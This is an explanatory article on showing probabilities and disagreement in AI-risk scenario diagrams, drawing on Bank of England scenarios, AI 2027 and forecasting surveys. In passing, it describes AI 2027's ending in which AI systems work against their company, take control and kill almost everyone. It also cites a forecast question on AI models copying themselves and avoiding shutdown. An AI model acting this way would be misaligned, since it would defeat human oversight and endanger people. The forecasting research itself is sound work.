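Members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee disagreed about how likely the scenarios were. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Summary, April 2026* (2026) records that Andrew Bailey, the governor, put most weight on scenario B and some on C. Dave Ramsden put equal weight on A and B. Catherine Mann expected stronger knock-on effects than those in the scenarios, so none of the three lines matched her view.

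Another member, Alan Taylor, later objected to the missing forecast, saying in the speech *Central reservations* that scenarios "cannot provide a baseline probability distribution" (Taylor, 2026). A reader of the April report could see what might happen if oil reached $130, but couldn't work out the chance of inflation going above 4%. Taylor also argued that every scenario departs from some central case, so the Bank needs a central forecast even when it doesn't publish one.

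The first point is right, but the second is too strong. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, a history of how central banks assess risk. In June 2020, staff at the European Central Bank wrote three pandemic scenarios before choosing one as the baseline. AI scenario writers are often in a similar position, because there is no accepted central forecast to depart from.

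Taylor cites Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, who warned that people may wrongly take the middle one of an odd number of scenarios as the central forecast. Several committee members favoured B, so a reader who assumed this in April would have been roughly in line with them. The assumption is riskier with AI. If a designer draws one future in which AI cures most diseases, one in which little changes and one in which everyone dies, readers may assume the designer expects little to change.

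The three scenarios also changed two assumptions at once. Taylor's speech includes a grid of all nine combinations of three energy price paths and three strengths of knock-on effect. The Bank had published only the three on the diagonal, so readers couldn't tell how much of the inflation in scenario C came from energy prices and how much from wages and other prices. AI scenarios have the same weakness when they pair fast progress with reckless companies and slow progress with careful ones. Adding a scenario with fast progress and careful companies would show which assumption matters more.

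### How the choice of scenarios directs attention

Central banks rarely present more than one or two scenarios at a time. The BIS article warns that choosing which to present can draw attention to some risks and away from equally important ones. Authors also have to decide how severe to make each scenario. A mild scenario is more likely to happen, but readers learn little from it. They learn more from a severe one but may think it too unlikely to matter.

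Taylor said that the energy prices in C were at roughly the 95th percentile of what financial markets considered possible in April. In November, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) projected that inflation would reach around 5% by mid-2027, between the peaks in B and C. Anyone who had treated the three lines as the only options would have had no plan for that level. The Bank had resumed publishing a central projection by then, and the November report presented two scenarios alongside it.

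Including people's response to the danger also makes a large difference to a scenario. In a model in the BIS article, a shock would raise inflation by two percentage points if nothing else changed, but higher interest rates halve the rise. A chart that shows only the final result makes the shock look mild. Similarly, a story in which an AI accident frightens governments into preventing a catastrophe could make the original danger look small. The label should indicate whether the scenario includes such a response.

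Some authors choose their scenarios more systematically. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* has five main scenarios, which differ in how fast AI improves and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each has two endings, making ten in all. This structure makes the choice of scenarios easier to examine, but the number of endings doesn't show how probable each one is. A reader who considered all ten equally likely would give each one 10%. If the authors added an eleventh, the same reader would lower that to about 9% without having learned anything about AI.

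### Why details make a story more convincing

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because P(A and B) can't be greater than P(A). People often judge the more detailed story to be more probable, a mistake that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. Their paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes an experiment with 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations that year.

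The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. The second event is a special case of the first, yet the forecasters rated it more than three times as likely. The invasion presumably raised their estimate because it gave them a reason why relations would be suspended.

Some critics think people make this mistake only because they misunderstand the question. Wording does affect how many people make it. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, which asked about heart attacks, the share fell from 65% to 25% when the question used counts out of 100 people instead of percentages. But the forecasters can't have misread one option in the light of the other, since each group saw only one version.

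Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), by the psychologist John Carroll, describes an experiment done before the 1976 US presidential election. People who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning considered a Carter victory more likely than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Carroll found a similar effect with a college football team's season. In a 1977 study, Lee Ross and colleagues asked people to explain an event in the later life of a psychiatric patient. Explaining the event made it seem more likely, even to people who knew from the start that it was hypothetical.

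Later work reproduced the effect with other events, such as being arrested or winning a contest. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Imagining it made the disease seem more likely when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and tiredness, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

None of these experiments used stories about AI. If the results carry over, a vivid story about an engineered virus will raise readers' estimates, while a vague one about humanity slowly losing influence could lower them. Adding a second story with a different outcome may reduce bias. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) found that people were less biased towards an outcome they had explained if they also explained a plausible alternative.

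### AI 2027 and its date

The best-known detailed AI scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems come close to automating all programming in early 2027 and surpass the best humans at every mental task by the end of the year. China steals one of the models, which narrows OpenBrain's lead. When OpenBrain's staff find signs that their AI is working against them, a committee votes on whether to slow down.

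Readers can then choose between two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, the AI systems gradually take control, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, which turns out to work.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview, Eli Lifland says that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. On the most important points, such as whether AI would have the wrong goals and how far governments would get involved, they tried to write what they considered most likely. They knew that many of the details were improbable. For example, Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI develops.

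A story made up of likely details can still be unlikely as a whole. If a story has ten details and each has an 80% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a typical future either. Lifland imagined a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary. An author who always chose the likelier option would never include such an event, but the chance of at least one over five years is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or about 84%. A realistic story therefore needs some surprises, even though each one probably won't happen. Lifland thought *AI 2027* should probably have had more surprises.

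#### How people read the year

The title made 2027 look like a firm prediction. In an introduction to the original edition, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had written only that it was "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. When the host of the Lawfare podcast asked Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, what future people could expect, he replied that the scenario was just one of many. In November 2025, the authors added a note to the website "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later.

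The difference between a mode and a median can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for when AI will surpass people at everything:

| By the end of 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 13% | 10% | 8% | 49% |

If no later year has more than 8%, the most likely year is 2027. But someone who saw only "2027" wouldn't know that this forecaster's median is in 2030, or that the forecaster sees an 80% chance that it won't have happened by the end of 2027.

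The speed of events within the story is just as uncertain. The authors wrote that progress from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses everyone could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. A process that takes 12 months in the story could therefore take anything from 2.4 months to five years.

The authors now expect the first stage later than in the story. That stage is the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. A designer who puts *AI 2027* on a timeline should label the date "most likely year,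 as judged in April 2025" and mark the current median separately.

#### What the two endings leave out

Lifland said the authors wrote two endings partly to show what success might look like, and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident in it than they were. Hirt and Markman's result suggests that writing two endings was a good idea.

Readers can take two endings shown side by side to mean that each has a 50% chance. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, understood that the authors considered the race ending more likely, and Lifland didn't disagree. The slowdown ending also depends on luck. The authors tried to write a version that would end well even if a pause of two or three months wasn't long enough to make the AI safe, but they couldn't make the politics realistic.

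The committee's vote therefore doesn't decide the outcome on its own. The company may race or slow down, and in either case its AI may turn out safe or dangerous, which makes four possibilities. The story describes only two of them, racing with dangerous AI and slowing down with safe AI. A diagram with one fork marked "race" and "slow down" would suggest that slowing down is enough to make the AI safe. Adding a second fork after each choice, marked "safe" and "dangerous", would show that the AI could still be dangerous if the company slows down.

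### Working out weights for a set of scenarios

Taylor suggested that the Bank could give the public some guidance on how likely its scenarios are. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025) introduced one way to get figures for this. Its method, scenario synthesis, finds the weights that make the combined scenarios best match a separate forecast of the same quantity.

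The method needs a full probability distribution for each scenario, not just a line. It also needs a reference distribution, which covers all the possible outcomes without assuming any of the scenarios. This can come from a survey, a statistical model or market prices. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the scenarios' distributions, their weighted mixture is

*f*(*y*) = *w*₁*p*₁(*y*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*y*) + *w*₃*p*₃(*y*),

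where the weights add up to 1. A computer then looks for the weights that make *f* hardest to tell apart from the reference distribution, *p*. The measure of this is

∫ *f*(*y*)*p*(*y*) / (*f*(*y*) + *p*(*y*)) d*y*.

Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to draw an outcome from *f* or *p*, then shows the outcome to a judge who knows both distributions. The integral is the average probability the judge gives to the wrong source. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the two distributions are identical.

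In *Making scenarios add up*, Brignone, Goel and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the Bank's April scenarios, using a survey of British firms as the reference for inflation one year ahead. The weights were near zero for scenario A, nearly two thirds for B and one third for C. By the researchers' measure, the mixture covered 99% of the risks in the middle half of the firms' distribution, but only 87–89% without C.

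Labelling scenario A "0%" on this evidence would be a mistake. Inflation peaks at about the same level in A and B, so they are hard to tell apart using the data. Adrian, Giannone and colleagues point out that when two scenarios are very similar, the best fit may give all the weight to one of them, and a tiny change in the data can move all the weight to the other. They add a small penalty to make this less likely. The weights measure how well each scenario's numbers fit the reference, whereas Ramsden, who gave A and B equal weight, was judging the events themselves.

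The weights also depend on the reference. When Brignone and colleagues used market prices instead of the survey for interest rates, scenario C received two fifths of the weight and the mixture had two separate peaks. The choice of reference mattered even more in December 2007, just before the global financial crisis. According to Adrian and colleagues, staff at the New York Fed saw a roughly 15% chance that the US economy would shrink, while a survey of professional forecasters showed little such risk. A scenario about a credit crunch would get more weight if the reference were the staff's estimate rather than the survey.

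Sometimes no combination of scenarios fits the reference distribution. The Federal Reserve's 2007 scenarios put growth for the next year between −0.4% and 1.9%, but one reference distribution gave a 10% chance of growth below −1.7%. Adrian, Giannone and colleagues therefore include a "backstop", an artificial scenario with a very wide spread. If the backstop gets a lot of weight, the other scenarios probably leave out something important.

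### Trying the same calculation for AI

A much simpler version is possible with the LEAP survey's median forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050, which were 1% with slow progress, 5% with rapid progress and 2% overall. If *w* is the weight on rapid progress, then

5*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 2,

so *w* = 0.25. The experts seem to give rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75%.

The calculation gives a 24% probability of "rapid" progress with the forecasts for 2030 but 37.5% with those for 2100. The probability should be the same whichever deadline is used, because "rapid" always means rapid progress up to 2030. Rounding could explain the gap, but the method also has deeper problems.

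Medians don't combine in this way. Here are three invented experts who all give rapid progress a 10% chance:

| Expert | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5% | 2% | 0.65% |
| Second | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| Third | 3% | 5% | 3.2% |
| Median | 1% | 5% | 2% |

The medians are the same as LEAP's, so the formula again gives 25%, although nobody in the group believes that figure. The only reliable way to find the weight is to ask each expert for it.

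The calculation also assumes that progress must be either slow or rapid. Suppose a moderate scenario has a 2% risk. An overall risk of 2% is then consistent with any weight on rapid progress from 0% to 25%, as long as slow progress gets three times that weight and moderate progress gets the rest. Full scenario synthesis can often determine the weights of three scenarios because it compares whole distributions. Here the reference is a single probability, because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and one probability can't determine two unknown weights.

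Finally, the 2% comes from the same panel as the 1% and the 5%, so it is not an independent check. The Bank could compare its scenarios with the views of outside firms, whose inflation forecasts anyone can check a year later. Nobody has validated a reference distribution for AI catastrophe in this way. A designer can still use the equation to check one person's forecasts for consistency, but shouldn't publish the result as the probability of a scenario.

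### Choices for the diagram

Scenarios should have the same size, colour strength and line thickness only if their author considers them equally likely. If the author hasn't given any probabilities, the designer may have to use equal boxes anyway, and should print "No probabilities assigned. Equal boxes do not mean equal chances" beside them. An even number of scenarios leaves none in the middle, but may still suggest equal odds.

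If a scenario is given a probability, it should apply to a group of similar futures rather than to the exact story, because a story with dozens of details is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. For the race ending of *AI 2027*, the group could be "companies continue despite warnings and permanently lose control of AI". The probability then doesn't depend on details such as the year, the stolen model or the biological weapon.

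The diagram also needs a space for futures that nobody has described. Here is an example with invented figures, in which each symbol is a 1 in 20 chance:

```
Companies race and lose control       ■ ■ ■
Companies slow down and keep control  ▲ ▲
Futures not described here            □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
```

> These probabilities are one forecaster's judgment. The two stories in this article are examples of the first two groups, which together have a 5 in 20 chance. The other 15 symbols represent both good and bad futures.

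Unassigned probability needs a different label. If the forecaster had given 15% to the first group and said nothing about the second, the remaining 85% would cover both the slowdown and everything else. The designer should combine the last two rows and label the result "85%, not divided between slowing down and other futures". Drawing the slowdown with no symbols would make it look impossible, and splitting the 85% evenly would show a forecast that the forecaster never made.

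## Showing disagreement between forecasters

The symbols in the last diagram divide up one person's beliefs. A chart of several forecasters has to show how much their probabilities differ, which for AI risk can be by a factor of more than a hundred.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

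Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end | Average at the end |
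|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% | 0.46% |
| 11 concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% | 23.8% |

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, but few participants had changed their minds much. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI, not because of anything the sceptics had told them.

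The organisers picked these forecasters because they disagreed, and made the two groups the same size. A chart of their forecasts therefore can't show how common either view is among experts.

### One number for both groups

A designer who can show only one mark has to choose a rule for combining the forecasts, and for AI risk forecasts that choice greatly affects the probability shown.

| Rule | Result |
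|---|---|
| Average of all 22 forecasts | 12.1% |
| Average of the two group medians | 10.1% |
| Median of all 22 forecasts | 2.2% |
| Geometric mean of the odds, using the two group medians | 1.7% |

The two groups' forecasts don't overlap, so the median of all 22 is 2.2%, halfway between the highest sceptic's forecast (2%) and the lowest concerned participant's (2.4%). Nobody gave a forecast between those two, and the other 20 forecasts could have been quite different without changing the median.

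The last rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% has odds of 0.25, and 0.12% has odds of about 0.0012. Their geometric mean is √(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173, which converts back to a probability of 0.0173/1.0173, or 1.7%. Odds are better than probabilities for this purpose because the geometric means of the probabilities, 1.5% for catastrophe and 89.4% for no catastrophe, add up to 9% less than 100%.

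Plain averages mostly reflect the high forecasts, while geometric means of the odds are very sensitive to tiny ones. If the sceptics' median were 0.0001% instead of 0.12%, the average of the medians would still be about 10%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%. The plain average is correct for a reader who thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right, since 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean is a compromise that raises the sceptics' odds and lowers the other group's by the same factor.

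The same problem affects larger groups. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted 163 forecasts of AI extinction from the 2022 tournament into yearly risks. The plain mean was 0.12% a year, the median 0.013% and the geometric mean 0.0055%. Over the 78 years to the end of 2100, these come to about 9%, 1% and 0.4%. Grilo left out seven people who had answered exactly zero, because including them would have made the geometric mean zero. That is understandable, but it removes the most sceptical people from the summary.

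Some evidence favours medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the 38 tournament questions with known answers, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But it was no more accurate than extending the current trend, and success on questions with answers by 2025 doesn't show which way of combining forecasts is best for 2100.

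### Linear and logarithmic axes

If the diagram shows both groups separately, the designer doesn't have to combine their forecasts, but still has to choose between a linear and a logarithmic axis. A logarithmic axis shows ratios, so the gap between 0.1% and 1% looks as large as the gap between 1% and 10%.

A pseudo-logarithmic axis is approximately linear for small values and approximately logarithmic for large ones. Unlike a true logarithmic axis, it can include zero. One version places a forecast of *x*% at a distance from zero proportional to arsinh(*x*/2).

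The table shows how far along a 150-millimetre axis each forecast would appear. The logarithmic axis runs from 0.01% to 100%, and the others start at zero.

| Forecast | Linear | Logarithmic | Pseudo-logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptics' median) | 0.2 mm | 40 mm | 2 mm |
| 1% | 1.5 mm | 75 mm | 16 mm |
| 10% | 15 mm | 113 mm | 75 mm |
| 20% (concerned median) | 30 mm | 124 mm | 98 mm |
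| 75% | 113 mm | 145 mm | 141 mm |

On the linear axis, the sceptics' median is almost at zero, so readers may think the sceptics consider a catastrophe impossible. But many of them were uneasy about their own forecasts, and one told the researchers that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

On the logarithmic axis, the same 0.12% is more than a quarter of the way along, which could make it look substantial. Its position also depends on where the axis starts. If the designer extended the axis down to 0.0001% to include the lowest sceptic's forecast, the 0.12% mark would move to just past the middle.

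The choice of axis changes which group looks more divided. The concerned group's forecasts span 52.6 percentage points and the sceptics' only 2, so on a linear axis the sceptics look unanimous. But the sceptics' highest forecast is 20,000 times their lowest, compared with 23 times for the concerned group, so on a logarithmic axis the sceptics look more divided.

A linear axis is better for comparing expected harm, because each extra percentage point adds the same number of expected deaths, while a logarithmic axis is better for showing how differently people judge a small risk. Neither axis shows whether the difference between forecasts matters for policy. One participant saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity, because both were far too high.

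The main argument against logarithmic axes is that many people can't read them. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed Americans the same death figures on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. When asked in which of two weeks more people had died, about 84% of those who saw the linear graph answered correctly, compared with about 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. That question was about the slope of a rising curve, and reading the position of a labelled dot should be easier. Still, designers who use a logarithmic axis for the public should print the number beside every important mark.

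### The tournament on a pseudo-logarithmic axis

Shendruk's chart of the 2022 tournament, published in September 2026, uses a pseudo-logarithmic axis. According to a note, this leaves more space for forecasts between 1% and 10%. With the formula above, that range would take up 60 of the 150 millimetres, compared with 13.5 on a linear axis. Shendruk may have used a different constant, but the effect is similar.

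This is a reasonable choice for comparing the groups, because a linear axis would crowd the medians of the superforecasters (0.38%), the AI experts (3%) and the group that Shendruk calls general existential risk experts (4.75%) into the first 5% of its length.

The chart compresses differences at both ends of its scale. A forecast of 75% appears less than twice as far from zero as one of 10%. Everything under 0.1% is within about two millimetres of zero, although some of the largest disagreements are in that range. Grilo's yearly figures imply that the middle 90% of the non-zero answers ran from roughly 0.0001% to 37% by 2100. Shendruk argues that the estimates vary widely, but the chart understates how far apart the low ones are.

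The top of the chart needs correcting too. Shendruk gives about 75% as the top of nearly every group's range, but the highest forecast in Grilo's data is 3.19% a year, which amounts to about 92% by 2100. The shared maximum also suggests a cut-off, and the organisers did shorten the axes of some of their own plots. A designer who cuts off outliers should say how many are missing.

Shendruk describes the participants as 169 experts in AI and forecasting. Hadshar, who co-wrote a summary of the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Many of the experts specialised in dangers other than AI, such as pandemics or nuclear war. A chart should therefore show the size of each group, especially since the highest median came from only about 15 people.

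The chart also includes the general public, whose answers depended heavily on how the organisers asked. In an experiment raised in discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. The odds version came with examples of very unlikely events, so the format may not explain the whole difference. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested this. Groups shown on the same axis should have answered the same question in the same format.

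### Drawing every forecast

Averages can also make a divided group look undecided. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating for "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" was 3.13, close to neutral. But safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

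Field concludes that experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Field infers this from certain beliefs tending to go together, which could also happen if opinion varied smoothly from one extreme to the other. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and only 9% of those who replied were safety researchers. The survey is a good reason to check for clusters before averaging forecasts, but it is weak evidence for showing two clusters in a diagram.

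Readers are more likely to notice clusters of forecasts if they can see the individual forecasts. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, using forecasts of global temperature up to 2099. In their first experiment, they analysed answers from 440 Americans, who saw all 22 forecasts as separate lines, a selection of nine, a band covering 95% of them, or a 95% band with a 50% band inside it. Participants then chose the pattern that matched the forecasts from options such as an even spread, a bell curve or two clusters.

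People generally recognised the pattern best with 22 lines. The difference was largest for evenly spread forecasts, where people who saw the lines were 64 percentage points more likely to be right than people who saw the double band. The bands, especially the double one, led people to see a bell curve when there wasn't one. That would be a serious mistake with the 22 AI forecasters, because readers would think most of the forecasts were in the middle.

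Nine lines worked less well than showing every forecast. They usually did better than bands, but had no clear advantage when people had to identify two clusters in the final year. Zou and colleagues chose nine partly because earlier work by Padilla and others on COVID-19 forecasts suggested that about that many might balance trust with ease of reading. Showing every forecast is safer for a group as divided as the AI forecasters.

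The answer options were also drawings of separate lines, which probably gave that format an advantage, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. They also asked about the pattern in a single year, with dots as the options, and the results were mostly in the same direction but less certain.

#### Giving some forecasts more weight

The second experiment, with 796 people, tested drawing some of the nine lines thicker or less transparent if many of the 22 forecasts were close to them. This hardly affected how well people recognised the overall pattern. The thickest lines improved recognition of two clusters by 13 percentage points, but there was no consistent benefit.

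Fading did affect how people judged the extremes. When the outermost lines were very faint, people were more likely to place the realistic upper limit below the highest forecast. Only 2% of participants said they couldn't make out the faintest two lines, so people seem to have taken faintness as a sign that a forecast was less plausible.

Zou and colleagues suggest that fading less credible forecasts could keep them visible without encouraging people to treat them as equally likely. Climate scientists can at least judge a model's credibility by checking how well it reproduces past temperatures. Nobody has a comparable reason to fade one AI forecaster's estimate and not another's, because the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved tournament questions and their views on long-term risk. Fading the estimates furthest from the rest would only penalize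 people for disagreeing. Until someone finds a better basis for weighting, diagrams should give every AI forecaster the same mark.

### What the spread leaves out

A chart that plots every forecast shows how much the forecasters disagree, which isn't the same as how uncertain the outcome is. Readers easily confuse the two, as many did with the Bank of England researchers' dot plot of inflation forecasts.

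Forecasters can agree closely and all be wrong. In 2022, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. But both groups overestimated progress on hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $4.50 or $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it actually cost $7.50. In both cases, a band between the two groups' medians would not have included the result.

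Shared errors are especially hard to see. Suppose each forecaster's error has a variance of σ², and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error of *n* forecasters is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

The average of 100 independent forecasts typically has a tenth of the error of a single forecast. If the correlation between forecasters' errors, ρ, is 0.5, the average has 71% of the error of a single forecast, and adding more people barely helps. The spread of the forecasters' dots on the chart reflects only the errors they don't share, which have a variance of σ² × (1 − ρ), where σ is each person's typical error. When ρ is 0.9, the dots have a standard deviation of about a third of σ, so the group looks far more reliable than it is.

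About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Effective altruists have worried about AI risk for years, so many of these experts had probably read the same arguments. This doesn't make the arguments wrong, but forecasts that rely on the same arguments are weaker evidence than an equal number of independent forecasts.

Readers can also mistake a confidence interval around a group's median for a measure of confidence about the future of AI. The intervals in the tournament's results show how precisely the organisers knew what the median person in each group would forecast. With four times as many forecasters, the intervals would be about half as wide, even if each person was as unsure as before. The caption should therefore say "uncertainty about the group's median", not just "95% confidence".

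### Showing what people disagree about

The size of a disagreement also depends on the question. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants about much more than existential catastrophe.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
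| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The full chart shows that both groups expect very capable AI this century, and that much of their disagreement is about how soon it would become dangerous. The third row alone would suggest that one group takes AI seriously and the other doesn't.

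The figures of 30% and 40% are for a question that has a longer deadline and also covers milder outcomes, such as a halving of the population or very low human well-being. The table can't show how much of the agreement comes from the extra 900 years and how much from the broader definition. Placing this row directly under the existential catastrophe row without explaining the difference would make the groups seem closer than they are.

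Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides' forecasts closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. A chart shouldn't imply that a few more years of evidence will end the disagreement.

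The 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in four months of discussion, even though both groups had incentives to share their best arguments.

### A chart of both groups

The most useful chart would show each forecaster as a dot, with a separate row, a median and a sample size for each group. Here is a simpler version for the adversarial collaboration, with only the ranges and medians, on a logarithmic axis:

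```
            0.0001%   0.001%    0.01%     0.1%      1%        10%       100%
            |         |         |         |         |         |         |
Sceptics    ├──────────────────────────────●───────────┤
(11 people)                                 0.12%

Concerned                                               ├────────●───┤
(11 people)                                                      20%
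```

> The chart summarises 22 people's forecasts of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Each step along the axis multiplies the probability by ten. Each line runs from the lowest to the highest forecast in a group, and the dot marks the median. The lines show how much people differed, not how unsure each person was. Organisers chose these people in 2023 because they disagreed, so the chart doesn't show how common each view is.

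Replacing the lines with 22 dots would show whether any other forecasts were close to the lowest sceptic's, which a range can't show. Anyone who answered exactly zero should get a dot in a separate column marked "0%" to the left of the axis, because plotting them at a tiny number would show an answer they didn't give.

The chart has no overall average because the groups are equal in size only by design. If an editor insists on an average, the label should give the method, as in "average of the two group medians: 10%", and the chart should still show the group medians. An overall median is more defensible for a survey that tried to represent a whole profession, but the chart should still show the individual answers, the number of people invited and the number who replied.

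## How displayed uncertainty affects trust, concern and action

Experiments suggest that the fear of losing an audience by admitting uncertainty is mostly unfounded for numerical ranges, but more reasonable for vague caveats and reports of disagreement. Scientists, journalists and doctors often have this fear. The designer of a chart showing two groups of forecasters whose estimates differ more than a hundredfold might also worry that readers will decide nobody knows anything and stop listening, even though the chart may be accurate.

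### Ranges and vague caveats

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone saw an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

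The table shows the combined results of the four online experiments, in standard deviations, compared with people who saw only the estimate.

| What people were asked about | Effect of a range | Effect of a vague caveat |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number is | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 (could be chance) | −0.21 |

If trust follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.15 standard deviations means that about 44% of people who saw a range trusted the number more than the typical person who saw no range. That share would be 50% if the range had no effect, and it was about 29% for the vague caveat.

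The caveat may reduce trust more than the range does because readers have to guess how wrong the estimate could be. The unemployment range extended less than 5% either side of the estimate, but someone who read only "somewhat higher or lower" could imagine a much larger error. Adding just the word "estimated" or "around", by contrast, didn't make people see the number as less certain.

Readers may also find it hard to tell whether a range is wide. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. If the same is true for estimates of AI risk, readers could treat a range of 1% to 20% much like one of 4% to 6% unless the caption explains how wide the range is.

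The fourth experiment used figures on migration, a more divisive subject. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but they responded to added uncertainty in about the same way as everyone else. On the BBC website, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Those who saw the rate as "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought it slightly less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but trusted it about as much.

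All these figures described the past or present. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues also tested a forecast in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). In May 2020 they told some of 2,309 UK adults that about 591 people a day would die of Covid-19 in the coming week. Adding the range, 371 to 1,081, didn't clearly reduce trust in the number or in the people who produced it, but a vague caveat reduced trust in the number.

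Of these experiments, this one is the closest to an AI forecast, but the differences are still big. The Covid forecast came from models of an epidemic that was already happening, and anyone could check it a week later.

### When probabilities increase trust

Showing uncertainty can also make people trust a forecast more. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) found that people trusted weather forecasts more and made better decisions with them when the forecasts included numerical uncertainty.

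*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes an experiment in which 304 students decided, for 120 simulated winter days, whether to spend $1,000 on salting a town's roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%.

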